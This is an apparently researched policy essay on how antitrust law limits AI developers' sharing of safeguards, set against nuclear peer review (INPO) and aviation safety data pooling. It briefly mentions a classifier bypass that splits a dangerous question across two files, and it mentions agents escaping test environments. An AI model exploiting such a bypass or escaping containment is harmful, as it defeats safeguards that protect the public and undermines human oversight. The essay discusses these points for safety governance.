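A contract to test each other's models would also be an agreement between competitors, which is suspect under competition law (antitrust law, in the United States). Rivals are supposed to guess at each other's plans, because a company that can only guess has to keep its prices down and keep improving its products in case the others do so first.

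### How talking to a rival can break the law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade", but courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, describes two ways courts identify these. They treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", whatever the reasons behind them. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms.

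Exchanges of information usually fall under the rule of reason, but they can be unlawful even if nobody promises anything. Suppose two companies both charge $10 for the same amount of use of an AI model, and each would like to win customers by cutting its price to $9. If they tell each other next month's prices, each can match the other's cut the same day, so a cut wins no customers and both keep charging $10.

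Information is "competitively sensitive" if it helps a company predict a rival's next move in the market and adjust its own. A legal analysis on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, lists price, output, customers, costs and strategic plans as examples. Current or future figures are more sensitive than old ones, and one company's figures more than an industry average. Publicly available figures are hardly sensitive.

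In July 2026 the Third Circuit, a US federal appeals court, revived a lawsuit against Atlantic City casinos that used the same pricing software. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the claim rests on current, nonpublic prices and occupancy figures, which each casino allegedly knew its competitors were also supplying. The Ninth Circuit had rejected a similar case about Las Vegas in 2025. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) interprets both rulings as depending on whether the software pooled nonpublic information from competitors. The casinos allegedly sent their data to a software vendor, so passing information through a third party, such as the Frontier Model Forum, does not by itself make an exchange lawful.

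European Union law covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. Mayer Brown reports that the European Commission believes it can pursue collusion through pricing algorithms by showing an exchange of information, without proving a formal agreement. Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry* reports that in 2020 the Commission fined several buyers of ethylene, a raw material for plastics, €260 million for aligning their positions before and during price negotiations. The same article treats the sharing of supplier audits among a group of more than 50 chemical companies as legitimate cooperation.

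In the European case closest to AI safeguards, the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million in 2021 for colluding with Daimler on diesel exhaust cleaning. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the cartel. All three could clean exhaust better than the law required, but they agreed on the size of the tanks that hold the cleaning fluid and so avoided competing over how clean their cars would be. The Commission did not object to some of their other technical cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for the tanks.

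### The 2014 statement and the 2015 Act

American companies used to worry that warning each other about hackers might break antitrust law. On 10 April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two federal agencies that enforce it, issued a joint policy statement to reassure them. The statement said that "properly designed" sharing of threat information was "not likely to raise antitrust concerns" (Braverman, 2014, *FTC, DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement Encouraging Private Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*).

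Mondaq's *DOJ and FTC Issue Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* summarises the agencies' two reasons. Threat information is highly technical, and so very different from current or future prices and output. Sharing it also lowers companies' costs, which eventually benefits customers. The agencies' statement covered the technical traces of an attack, the signatures that software uses to recognise one, and defensive measures. The National Law Review quotes the agencies' warning to companies not to use such sharing as "a cover to fix prices, allocate markets, or otherwise limit competition".

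The statement explains how two agencies intend to use their powers, and it doesn't change the law. Venable's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014) notes that the statement offered no safe harbour (a guarantee that conduct within set limits is lawful) and no protection from liability. A customer or a state attorney general could still sue, although a court might find the statement persuasive.

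Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with the government and with each other, and protects them from lawsuits if they follow its rules. Under the Act, companies also do not violate antitrust law by exchanging these things for cybersecurity purposes. That exemption does not cover price fixing, dividing up markets, or exchanging price or cost information, customer lists or plans for future competition.

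The Act probably protects a developer that warns others about a method of breaking into its servers to steal model weights. It is less clear whether it covers a warning about a jailbreak that extracts advice on growing a virus, because the Act is about threats to computer systems, and a jailbroken system works normally apart from giving an answer it should have refused to give. The Act also excludes conduct that only breaks consumer terms of service, which could leave out some of the collection of model outputs for distillation.

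Nobody can rely on the Act for long, because a stopgap funding bill keeps it in force only until 11 December 2026. Congress wrote it to expire on 30 September 2025, and it lapsed briefly during that autumn's government shutdown, according to The IT Nerd's *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' blog post *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) counts a second lapse. The House of Representatives has voted to extend the Act to 2035 in its version of the annual defence bill, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, but by early November the Senate had not begun debating its own version. Another obstacle is that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's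 *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

### The September 2026 dispute over an exemption

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on developers to slow down until safety research catches up. He wanted companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and limits to development. A model that could break into software on its own, for instance, might have to pass agreed tests before anyone developed it further. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* quotes him as admitting that some useful forms of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support". He suggested that the government might mediate, or waive antitrust restrictions, and elsewhere asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

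Three days later Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He argued that regulation keeps newcomers out and that an exemption would shield the incumbents further. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who had called the leading laboratories a cartel, made a similar complaint. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, saw no need for a waiver. He said OpenAI had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, and cited airlines as an industry whose members cooperate on safety.

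The Justice Department was more welcoming. On 17 September Stanley Woodward, who then ran its antitrust division, said the department was considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance for AI. He added that any frontier laboratory with a concern would get a meeting, but that none had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* (in Spanish). On 7 October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had since approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

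Amodei and Lehane disagreed less than it seemed, because Lehane was talking about safety work that was already under way, while Amodei also wanted competitors to agree on limits to what they build, which is much harder to defend under antitrust law. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, made a similar distinction, saying that the antitrust laws don't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security, so it needs no exemption.

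By mid-November neither agency appeared to have issued guidance on AI safety. They were already rewriting their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, issued in 2000 and withdrawn in 2024. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November, surveyed antitrust specialists. Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. Several recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it currently intends to challenge a plan the company has described. One respondent noted that industries have a long history of "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications".

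### Six exchanges, from safe to risky

The table applies these rules to six things that a developer, firm A, might tell or promise a competitor, firm B. No court has ruled on any of them in a case about AI, and the facts of a case could change where an item ranks.

| Exchange | Risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A vulnerability report | Very low | Technical and defensive, much like the threat data in the 2014 statement |
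| A safeguard's design | Low | A defensive technique, provided that both firms stay free to improve on it |
| A measured block rate | Low for released models, higher for future ones | Close to a product test, but it may reveal an unreleased model's abilities |
| The cost of a safeguard | Moderate to high | Costs help a rival predict prices |
| A release date | High | A strategic plan that tells a rival when it can safely wait |
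| An agreement not to deploy without a given safeguard | Highest | A promise to limit what each firm sells |

Firm A should keep competitively sensitive information, such as release dates, out of its vulnerability reports to Firm B. Telling B that splitting a question between two files defeats A's classifier helps B protect its users, but adding that A will fix the problem before its new model ships in March reveals a release date.

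Sharing a design becomes legally risky when the firms also agree to limit what they do with it. If A and B exchange classifier designs and agree that neither will build a better one, they are doing what the German carmakers did. An agreement that everyone must use the same design could also shut out a company with a different method. A and B can avoid both problems if each firm decides for itself what to do with the design.

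It is less clear whether rivals may share their block rates. B could measure much of A's rate by sending requests to A's public service, so A reveals little by sharing the figure for a model already on sale. But if A learns privately that it blocks 95% of dangerous requests and every rival blocks 70%, it might let its own rate fall to 80% to save money. Publishing the figures would make such a cut embarrassing. A neutral body could also collect the rates and tell each firm only its own and the industry average.

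Costs appear on the usual lists of sensitive information, but how sensitive a cost figure is depends on its form. Anthropic published the percentage of extra computing that its 2025 classifiers needed, which lets other developers judge whether the method is affordable. If a developer privately told a rival what its classifier costs in dollars per customer, the rival could estimate how far the developer is able to cut its prices, which neither firm needs to know to build a good classifier.

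The last item is an agreement about conduct, and a court might treat it as a limit on output. Good motives may not make it lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". One of the Chamber of Commerce's respondents thought the case might stop courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition at all. A developer would then have to defend its agreement by its benefits to customers, such as a more reliable product. That would be difficult for a biology safeguard, which mostly protects people who aren't customers.

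The design of the agreement affects the antitrust risk. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) describes four versions of a scheme in which developers stop work when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities. In the first, each developer decides for itself under public pressure, and Felstead sees little risk because there is no agreement. The second is a collective agreement, which he considers by far the riskiest. In the third, each developer contracts with a common auditor. He thinks this is easier to defend, though one firm's failed test would still hold back another firm's product. The fourth makes pausing a legal duty, so developers would not be conspiring by doing it.

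A promise to install a safeguard before release restricts developers less than a pause, because any firm can release its model as soon as the safeguard works. It resembles an ordinary product standard, so it has a better chance under the rule of reason. Each developer could avoid most of the legal risk by making the promise publicly and independently, as frontier developers already do in their safety policies.

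### Does competition law explain the silence?

Anthropic asked in 2024 for guidance on what AI companies may do together. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of an antitrust case may deter safety collaboration even if it is not well founded. The fear has some basis, since a company that loses a private antitrust case pays three times the damage it caused, and state attorneys general need not follow a federal agency's promise of leniency. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI). Legal 500 reports that the complaint relies partly on the essay and on rival executives' public support for it.

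The lawsuit, however, alleges an agreement to slow down, which is different from sharing a safeguard. Forum members already exchange jailbreaks and have cooperated against distillation, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran a pilot in which each evaluated the other's models. When a reporter asked about the distillation work, the acting head of the antitrust division said only that his team monitors information-sharing in AI, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). OpenAI's policy chief says the companies can talk about safety without a waiver.

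Competition law is also a poor explanation for what developers share. They exchange vulnerabilities but apparently few designs, although a design carries only slightly more legal risk. If competition law were the main obstacle, they would exchange both freely and keep quiet about costs and release dates. Their commercial interest in guarding designs explains the pattern better. Competition law also does little to stop a developer from publishing a design on its own, as Anthropic has done, so it cannot explain why others don't.

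Competition law probably slows and narrows sharing, as the Forum's long legal preparations and its request to Congress for guidance suggest. Outsiders also never see the exchanges that a company's lawyers stopped. Developers could settle much of the question by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter on a plan to exchange classifier designs that excludes discussion of prices, costs or release dates. If the Department approved and developers still didn't share the designs, they would need another explanation for withholding them.

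## Confidential peer review in the nuclear industry

American nuclear operators have shared their methods since 1979, although some of them now compete to sell electricity. They rely on confidential peer reviews run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in which experienced staff from other operators inspect a plant and nobody publishes the findings. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the co-chairman of the White House commission on the disaster said the commission might recommend a similar body for offshore drilling, Claims Journal reported.

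### From Three Mile Island to INPO

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misunderstood what was happening, and part of the reactor's fuel melted. According to Jack Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had suffered essentially the same failure 18 months earlier. The shift supervisor there worked out the cause and saved the reactor, but the operators at Three Mile Island never heard about it.

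A presidential commission on the accident told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. The utilities founded INPO the same year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, kept checking whether plants obeyed the rules, while INPO judged them against a higher standard that the industry had helped to write.

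INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. INPO is a non-profit with 22 members, including every company licensed to operate or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States. Its budget is about $110 million, mostly from members' dues. It has about 305 permanent employees, plus others on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months at a time. Its board consists of its chief executive and the chief executives of member companies, so the companies INPO inspects also govern it. It also has an advisory council of people from outside the industry.

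### One plant's evaluation

Suppose that mechanics at a hypothetical Plant A often reassemble its backup pumps badly. INPO would probably notice before visiting, because every plant sends it monthly operating data, as well as reports on equipment failures. INPO's staff study these records and watch crews at work during a busy period, such as a refuelling shutdown.

A full review then brings 18 to 25 people to the site. They follow the programme of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), an international body whose Atlanta centre INPO runs. Smaller visits take place between full reviews, so a plant has one or the other about every two years. Some team members work for INPO and others come from competing or neighbouring utilities, which expected to lend about 650 people for short assignments in 2025. The team judges the plant against written "performance objectives and criteria"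 for 15 areas, including maintenance, chemistry and leadership. Members also watch control room crews respond to a simulated emergency. The criteria set out what a plant should achieve, and each utility chooses how to achieve it.

At Plant A, the team might find that mechanics use an outdated procedure and that supervisors rarely watch the work. It would record this as an "area for improvement" and describe the gap and its causes. At an exit meeting, the utility's chief executive hears the findings and gets an overall score from 1 to 5. The team also passes on impressions it cannot fully document, such as that managers seem reluctant to hear bad news, so that the company can act before any problem affects the plant's results.

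Plant A must then correct the problem, and INPO checks that it has. If the plant asks for a support visit, INPO would pick somebody from a plant that repairs its pumps well. Good practice spreads mostly through such visitors, who teach their methods in person at another company and take home what they learn there.

If several plants have the same fault, INPO also writes to all of them. Its event reports have four levels, and members must act on the recommendations in the top two. Later review teams check whether they did. These recommendations are a benchmark that the public cannot read, but everyone INPO judges by them can. The first premise of the argument about AI safeguards requires only that those being judged can read the benchmark.

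Written guidance has not always been enough. Leaks in steam generators, the heat exchangers that produce steam for the turbines, caused several serious events in the 1980s, and the industry issued detailed instructions for inspecting the tubes. In 1995 the industry still had to ask INPO to make plants apply the instructions more consistently, and INPO began sending specialist teams the next year. Similarly, an AI developer might build a rival's classifier badly even with the full design, and publishing the design in a paper would not reveal the mistakes.

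### Why operators act on the findings

INPO cannot fine anyone or close a plant. It monitors weaker plants more closely and puts the weakest in a group called "Special Focus", where INPO can require them to carry out a recovery plan. According to INPO's Jeff Place, just under 70% of plants were in the category with the least supervision in January 2026 (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). If a company ignores INPO, INPO's chief executive contacts the company's chief executive and then its board of directors. As a last step, INPO can suspend the company's membership.

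Much of the pressure comes from other chief executives, who must all attend a meeting about the evaluations where those with poorly performing plants explain what went wrong and how they will fix it. Michael Morris, who then ran American Electric Power, told Claims Journal that "when the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately". He also said he always knew what was going on at his company's two nuclear units, but knew less about some of its coal-fired ones.

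Poor scores also cost plants money. Most American plants buy insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the utilities set up to cover damage to their plants and the cost of replacement electricity. Members have authorised INPO to share its evaluation reports with NEIL, and the results affect their premiums. Devanney thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He offers no figures, but NEIL would have to insure such a plant without the reports it has on all the others.

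The utilities also share the cost of accidents. The federal Price-Anderson Act requires the owners of all American reactors to contribute if the claims from an accident exceed the plant's own liability insurance. If 20 owners equally shared $6 billion of such claims, each would pay $300 million, including the 19 that did nothing to cause the accident. (The real law charges by reactor and caps the amount.) Sharing the cost gives every owner a reason to care how the others run their plants, but it also spares a careless owner most of the claims it causes. Inspections, and premiums that rise with bad scores, help to correct that.

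The title of Joseph Rees's 1994 book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, sums up his explanation of why the system works. One bad accident could turn the public against every reactor, so each company's future depends on the worst-run plant in the country. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan supports this explanation, since it led Germany to phase out its reactors and damaged prospects for new ones in the United States.

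INPO's reviews operate alongside regulation by the NRC. If INPO discovers that a plant has broken federal regulations, it tells the company to report the violation to the NRC, and makes sure the NRC finds out if the company doesn't. INPO's accreditation of training programmes also helps plants meet an NRC rule. The NRC would still inspect a company that shut INPO out, and could order it to stop operating.

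These pressures partly explain why reviewers don't go easy on each other, as OpenAI and Anthropic would be tempted to do if they tested each other's models. A reviewer from one utility seldom inspects a plant whose staff will soon inspect their own, and permanent INPO employees work alongside them. More importantly, a flattering report could leave the reviewer's company sharing the cost of an accident.

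### How much of the improvement is INPO's?

A year after Three Mile Island, American reactors ran about 60% of the time. By 2010 the industry had kept its capacity factor above 90% for three years, meaning it produced over 90% of what its reactors could generate at full power. INPO reports a median above 93% on a similar measure at the end of 2024, with workers' radiation doses and industrial accident rates near record lows. Output is a better measure of reliability than of safety, but the two are related because an unplanned shutdown strains a plant and sometimes begins with a safety fault.

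Nobody can say precisely how much of this INPO caused. Every utility joined, so there are no American plants outside the system for comparison, though reactors in countries that had no such body until WANO began in 1989 might provide a rough one. The NRC also tightened its rules after the same accident, and operators were gaining experience with plants that had been new in the 1970s. Devanney, who admires INPO's early work, attributes much of the improvement in the 1980s to growing demand for electricity in regions that had built too many power stations. He credits INPO with much of the rest, including shorter refuelling shutdowns. According to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), MIT researchers modelled INPO's effect in 1998 and concluded that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

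INPO's campaigns on single problems are easier to judge. Main generator failures doubled between 1999 and 2003, and the emergency shutdowns they caused rose from about two a year to about five. INPO began sending specialist teams in 2004 and stopped once performance had improved. But it starts such visits when results are unusually bad, so some of the recovery would probably have happened anyway. Generator problems later increased again, and INPO resumed monitoring them in 2016.

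Almost all of these figures come from INPO, and outsiders have trouble checking them. The industry aims to halve the number of "consequential events", which are warnings of more serious ones. In its chapter dated January 2025, INPO called this goal "challenging". A year later, Place said the industry had beaten its annual target every year. Both statements could be true if the early targets were easy, but the data needed to check this are on a members-only website.

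### Who sees what

| Audience | What it receives |
|---|---|
| The inspected company | The score, the written report and the team's spoken impressions |
| Other member companies | Standards, event reports and comparative performance data, but not the details of another plant's evaluation |
| NEIL | Evaluation reports and other data |
| The NRC | Event reports and some performance data; its inspectors can read evaluation reports |
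| The public | The NRC's own findings and the event reports that utilities must file with it |

The chief executives' meeting is an exception to the second row, since attendees hear at least something about the weakest plants. INPO also forbids members to use what they learn for competitive advantage, and it excludes electricity market data from the exchange. Both rules help with the antitrust problems that AI developers worry about.

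GAO found that the NRC inspectors stationed at each plant had to read INPO's evaluation reports, compare them with the NRC's own results and raise any serious difference with their superiors. But they could not keep the reports, copy them or base regulatory action on them. One likely reason is that the Freedom of Information Act gives anyone a right to records in the agency's files unless an exemption applies.

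### *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*

In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, used that right to ask the NRC for INPO's event reports. The reports contained analyses of incidents at plants, not scores. INPO had given them to the NRC on condition that the NRC would not release them without INPO's consent. The NRC refused the request under Exemption 4 of the Act, which protects "trade secrets and commercial or financial information" that is confidential.

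At first the courts applied a test from a 1974 case about companies with concessions in national parks. Under that test, information was confidential only if releasing it would probably make it harder for the government to get similar information in future, or would seriously harm the supplier's competitive position. The NRC had difficulty meeting the first condition, because it could order the utilities to hand over the reports. A panel of judges twice sent the case back for more evidence, and in 1991 asked for testimony from ordinary plant employees on whether confidentiality affected their willingness to talk to INPO.

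The full D.C. Circuit then reheard the case, *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), and sided with the NRC by seven votes to four. It held that commercial information given voluntarily to the government is confidential if the provider would not customarily release it to the public. The majority thought it "a matter of common sense" that people will stop cooperating if the government betrays their confidences. The employees' testimony was no longer needed, so the court never decided whether they would have been less frank.

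The campaigners warned that an agency and an industry could now conspire to keep information from the public, with the agency accepting documents as voluntary submissions instead of demanding them. They claimed that the NRC had planned much broader compulsory reporting until INPO offered a voluntary system. The court replied that the Act doesn't oblige agencies to use their powers in whatever way would make the most information public. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on that court, objected in dissent that suppliers could now make a whole category of information confidential just by withholding it for long enough. That seems right, and an industry could then justify keeping information secret by showing that it usually does so.

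In 2019 the Supreme Court went further in a case about grocery shops' income from food stamps. The Justice Department's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* explains that "confidential" now has its ordinary meaning of private or secret, and that agencies should stop asking whether disclosure would cause competitive harm. The ruling covers compulsory submissions as well as voluntary ones. If a developer gave a federal agency its classifier's miss rate under a promise of secrecy, a public records request for the figure would probably fail. But if the agency announces in advance that it will publish what it receives, the information generally loses its protection.

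### The critics' case and the argument from candour

GAO's main criticism was that confidentiality had begun to reduce what the regulator published. The NRC issues public notices about faults that might affect several plants, then about 90 a year. In about 12 cases over two years, it decided against a notice because INPO had already warned the industry. One case concerned relief valves with wrongly set nozzles, which had caused trouble at three plants over five years. Plants still got INPO's warning, but people living near them could not learn that the NRC considered the fault a wider problem. GAO recommended issuing notices even in such cases, though it acknowledged that utilities' own reports had already made many of the underlying facts public.

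Critics also fear that private inspection will displace public inspection. GAO found no sign at the time that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own, but in 1982 the agency had cut back one kind of team inspection because INPO was doing similar work. The question has returned with proposed changes to the NRC's oversight. In March 2026 the agency's senior official said the changes were largely a response to the industry's long record of good performance, according to the transcript published as the NRC's *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety* (2026). The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has cited the industry's safety culture to justify a plan for fewer inspections. He has worked for a utility and at INPO, which gives him unusual knowledge of both and makes outside scrutiny of his judgement more important. As the NRC inspects less, public confidence will have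 to depend more on INPO reports that the public cannot see.

INPO argues that candour needs confidentiality. It told GAO that employees would speak less openly if their words might appear in a newspaper, and that utilities would become defensive and aim only to satisfy the rules. A report that measures a plant against a standard of excellence lists shortcomings even if the plant is safe, so it could easily alarm readers. Robert Willard, INPO's chief executive, says it now tells the NRC far more than it did 13 years ago, which suggests that people can remain frank when a somewhat larger audience sees the information.

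The case for confidentiality is convincing for interviews and the team's spoken impressions, since few managers would want outsiders to read that their staff seem afraid of them. It is weaker for event reports, which mostly analyse incidents that are already public. INPO could also publish some results without naming anybody, such as how many plants received each score. If the share of plants with poor scores rose while the NRC was reducing inspections, people would have reason to object.

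### Start-ups that have not joined

INPO's universal membership may not last. Dozens of companies, many with founders from Silicon Valley, now want to build new kinds of reactor. Camacho asked the nine companies in a federal pilot programme about INPO membership. Only one, Natura Resources, belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join within the year, three others said they might join, and four didn't answer.

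The reluctant companies have some fair reasons. INPO developed around large conventional reactors, and an adviser to Aalo Atomics, which plans much smaller ones, said it was too early to commit because the NRC had not decided how to oversee them. Most of these companies have never run a reactor, so they haven't seen the savings that established operators credit to INPO. Place says recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Many also want to protect their designs, and INPO has had to sign confidentiality agreements with some just to talk to them. Devanney objects that the largest companies control INPO and have little wish to welcome competitors, and Aidan Gomez makes the same objection about AI standards.

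The figures show that the system depends on conditions that new firms may not share. They don't show that it is breaking down, since most of these firms have nothing to operate yet and a supplier programme is less than full membership. An established utility could lose its old plants if a start-up had an accident, but a start-up has much less to lose from an accident at an old plant. Insurers may eventually supply the missing incentive, since they use INPO's standards in deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

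### Could AI developers copy it?

An AI version of INPO would work best if frontier AI developers, like nuclear operators, were few in number, used similar technology, had a strong regulator, shared liability and did not compete over methods.

AI developers' technology is similar enough for them to learn from one another's failures. A jailbreak of one company's model is a warning to its rivals, much as a faulty valve at one nuclear plant is a warning to others with the same valve. Most frontier developers also use the same general kinds of safeguard. But models change much faster than reactors, so a review every two years would miss several generations. Even INPO no longer relies on visits alone and has monitored plants continuously since 2014. An AI body would need to monitor developers continuously from the beginning.

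Frontier AI also has few operators, at least for now. Twelve companies have published safety policies, a group small enough to meet in one room, as INPO's 22 members could. But a nuclear operator needs a licence, whereas anyone can download and run an open model. Reviews of the leading companies would not address a capable model released openly by a firm outside the group.

The comparison is weakest on regulation. The NRC licenses every commercial plant, keeps inspectors on site and can close a reactor. No American agency has comparable authority over frontier models. The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 shows that the government can intervene, but it did not come from a routine inspection, and California's law gives the state only summaries. Without such a regulator, a developer could leave the group when it received a bad report. The public would also have no independent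 inspection results to supplement the confidential ones. In the nuclear industry, those independent results are the main answer to the critics.

Developers do not share liability either. If one company's model helped somebody carry out an attack, its rivals would owe the victims nothing. The main loss they would share is damage to the industry's reputation, so each has much less at stake in its rivals' safety than a nuclear operator does. Governments or the companies themselves could change this. Six developers might set up a mutual insurer like NEIL, give it the results of confidential reviews and let it charge more to those with weak safeguards. Each would then have a financial reason to want honest reviews of the other five.

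Utilities win few customers by repairing pumps well, and many did not compete at all when they founded INPO. AI developers do compete on some safeguards, such as the precision of their classifiers, so they would hesitate to let a rival's engineer read a classifier's constitution or training data. The reactor start-ups are wary of exposing their designs for much the same reason. But reviewers from other companies could examine how a developer investigates suspicious accounts, responds to an incident or stops agents from escaping a test environment, and they would learn little that would help them compete. Such reviews would resemble INPO's, which mostly examine how people run a plant and leave its design to others.

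## Protected data pooling in aviation

OpenAI's Chris Lehane has cited the airline industry as an example of cooperation on safety. Airlines compete on fares and routes but share much information about their mistakes. American airlines collect records of what went wrong, remove the names of the people and firms involved, pool the resulting "de-identified data" and publish the remedies. Pilots supply many of the records, so the system works only if they trust that nobody will use their reports against them.

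### Four ways to collect a mistake

A pilot who climbs past her assigned altitude has reason not to report it, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, could suspend her licence, and her employer could discipline her.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in 1976. NASA runs it so that pilots don't have to admit mistakes to their regulator. Controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can also file reports. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), an accident report from the National Transportation Safety Board, describes how experts screen each report for urgent hazards, combine accounts of the same event, remove identifying details and add the result to a public database.

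In return the pilot gets limited immunity. A federal rule, 14 CFR 91.25, forbids the FAA from using these reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of the violation from radar, it can still put it on record, but it waives the penalty if the mistake was inadvertent, the pilot reported it within ten days and she had no other violation in the previous five years.

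Under the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), a committee of airline managers, union representatives and FAA staff reviews each report that an airline's employees file. If the committee accepts a report, neither the employer nor anyone else can use it as the basis for discipline. The committee rejects reports that are late or vague, and those that involve gross negligence, crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsehood. Air traffic controllers have a similar programme, and their union has agreements with 35 airlines to share reports from pilots and controllers.

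In Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), an airline searches data from its aircraft's recorders for patterns such as approaches that are too fast. Because the program does not rely on crews to report their mistakes, it finds ones they never noticed. The FAA has agreed not to use the data for enforcement except against criminal or deliberate acts.

The fourth programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), combines data from the other three with radar, weather and airport data. By 2024 it had more than 250 participants, including 45 airlines, and had access to recorder data from over 32 million flights. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds the airlines' data and de-identifies it. FAA staff cannot see which airline a record came from, according to *Peripheral Vision* (2015), an article in the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, *AeroSafety World*. Since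 the FAA doesn't possess the data, people cannot obtain it through the Freedom of Information Act.

Members must contribute at least one type of data and may use what they see only for safety. The agreements rule out commercial, competitive, punitive and litigation purposes. The programme's recruiters said in 2015 that no member had ever left because somebody misused its data.

### The legal protection and its exceptions

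Some reports do reach the FAA, for example through the ASAP committees, and 49 USC 40123 protects them. It bars the FAA from disclosing voluntarily provided safety information if the Administrator finds that disclosure would discourage people from providing that type of information, that receiving it helps the agency do its job, and that withholding it is consistent with the agency's responsibility for safety. The prohibition overrides other laws, including the Freedom of Information Act, and extends to any agency that receives the information from the FAA.

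The regulations in 14 CFR Part 193 set out how the FAA designates information as protected. The FAA may still disclose that information to correct a dangerous condition that would otherwise continue, or to support a criminal investigation. It can also use de-identified summaries to explain why it is changing a rule. The underlying statute does not bind private litigants. After a 2006 crash in Kentucky, a federal judge ordered the airline to hand over its Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) reports.

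The aviation statute provides a better basis for secrecy than the test of customary practice in *Critical Mass*, because an official has to find that secrecy serves safety and can't rely on an airline's habits alone. The official might still be too generous to the industry, but the finding is public and people can dispute it.

### One hazard, from closed records to public advice

Wing flaps give an aircraft extra lift at low speed. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines jet took off from Detroit without extending them and crashed, killing 156 people. A warning normally sounds if the flaps are in the wrong position, so a crew that forgets them usually stops, sets them and departs safely. Investigators don't hear of these events, though the flight recorder may have captured the warning, and the pilots may have filed a report explaining that a late runway change distracted them. An airline with three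 such events a year would probably think little of them, but someone who could see the records of 45 airlines might notice that late runway changes kept coming up.

ASIAS members can propose a "directed study" of a problem like this. If the programme's executive board approves, a working group gets closer access to the raw data than ordinary members have. The results go on a members-only website and reach everyone else through an FAA safety alert or the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a joint government-industry body that agrees on "safety enhancements", which airlines then commit to carrying out.

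In November 2014 the FAA issued an alert, SAFO 14005, about aircraft incorrectly configured for take-off, especially those with the wrong flap settings. Steve Charbonneau, a business aviation manager who recruited members for ASIAS, cited it to AeroSafety World as an example of how the programme's findings can be shared outside it. Any operator can read the alert, even one that has never contributed data, while the airlines and crews behind the data remain anonymous. The FAA can then use the pooled data to check whether a remedy has worked.

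The practice is therefore made public without the evidence for it. An operator loses little by not seeing the evidence if the advice is easy to adopt and makes sense in its own cockpits. Burdensome advice would be harder to contest, because the operator could not see how common the mistake was or how much the remedy had helped others.

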